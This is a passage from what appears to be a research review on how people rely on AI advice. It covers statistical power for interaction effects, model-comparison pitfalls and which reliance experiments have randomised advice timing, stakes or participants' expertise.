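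Predicting a new condition is harder than predicting new people in the same one. We could fit the models to participants with the 85% AI, then use them to predict what happens with the 60% AI. A model that fit only the first group's habits would probably fail. Berger and colleagues' signal detection model correctly identified the more accurate procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons, but they had estimated people's *d′* and *c* from the same datasets. The result therefore shows that the model describes those data well, but new data would be needed to show that it predicts.

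Adding a bias term to a model can improve its predictions even if the bias has no direct effect on reliance. If people report their beliefs inaccurately, the term can capture what they actually believe. Model comparison therefore works best alongside the randomised changes in beliefs.

### How many people it takes

Some of the most informative tests are tests for interactions, where one effect depends on another. For example, researchers could test whether early advice has less effect on people who have accurate figures about the AI than on people who don't.

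Suppose people's rates of agreement with the AI typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that early advice raises agreement by 10 points, we need about 100 people with early advice and 100 without. Suppose also that the effect is 10 points without accurate figures and 5 points with them. To have the same chance of detecting that 5-point difference, we need about 3,100 people in total, 16 times as many as in the first study. Each effect is estimated from only half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again, so we need four times as many people. The difference is also half as large as the original effect, which multiplies the required number by another four.

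The second film-trivia experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues shows the problem on a smaller scale. Without stakes, AI advice reduced how often people declined to answer by an estimated 15.9 percentage points (standard error 2.4). With stakes, the estimated reduction was 3.4 points larger, but the standard error of that difference was also 3.4. Stakes could therefore have made the effect anywhere from about 10 points stronger to about 3 points weaker.

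*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) sensibly chose its sample size by simulating the experiment with pilot data, and had 420 people in eight groups of 39 to 61. In our experiment, groups of about 50 would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were at least 20 points. Showing each person more moles would make their individual rates more precise, but it wouldn't remove real differences between people.

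A small experiment is especially unhelpful for testing an account that predicts no effect. Failing to find a statistically significant bias isn't enough to confirm the reliability account. Researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. Berger and colleagues, for instance, treated differences in accuracy of less than one percentage point as practically zero.

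### How much of this researchers have done

Biswas and colleagues came closest to this design, with regular feedback, repeated questions about beliefs and a performance bonus. But they tied accuracy to the task, measured beliefs without randomising them, and didn't manipulate a bias. The bonus also seems to have rewarded task performance rather than accurate estimates.

Other experiments include different parts of this design. The noisy-image study varied accuracy and gave plenty of feedback, but did not manipulate a bias. The radiologists stated probabilities, but they all used the same AI. In the re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues varied whether people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and found no clear difference in accuracy. They also found no fixed rule connecting the probabilities people stated with their yes-or-no predictions, so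 a stated belief may not be an exact guide to a decision.

More experiments could easily randomise whether participants answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice and four showed the advice from the start, so only about two can have used both. Only two of the 22 had participants with expertise in the subject or in AI. Recruiting 3,000 dermatologists for one experiment is hardly possible, so the larger tests will probably have to use laypeople, with smaller studies to check whether experts respond the same way.
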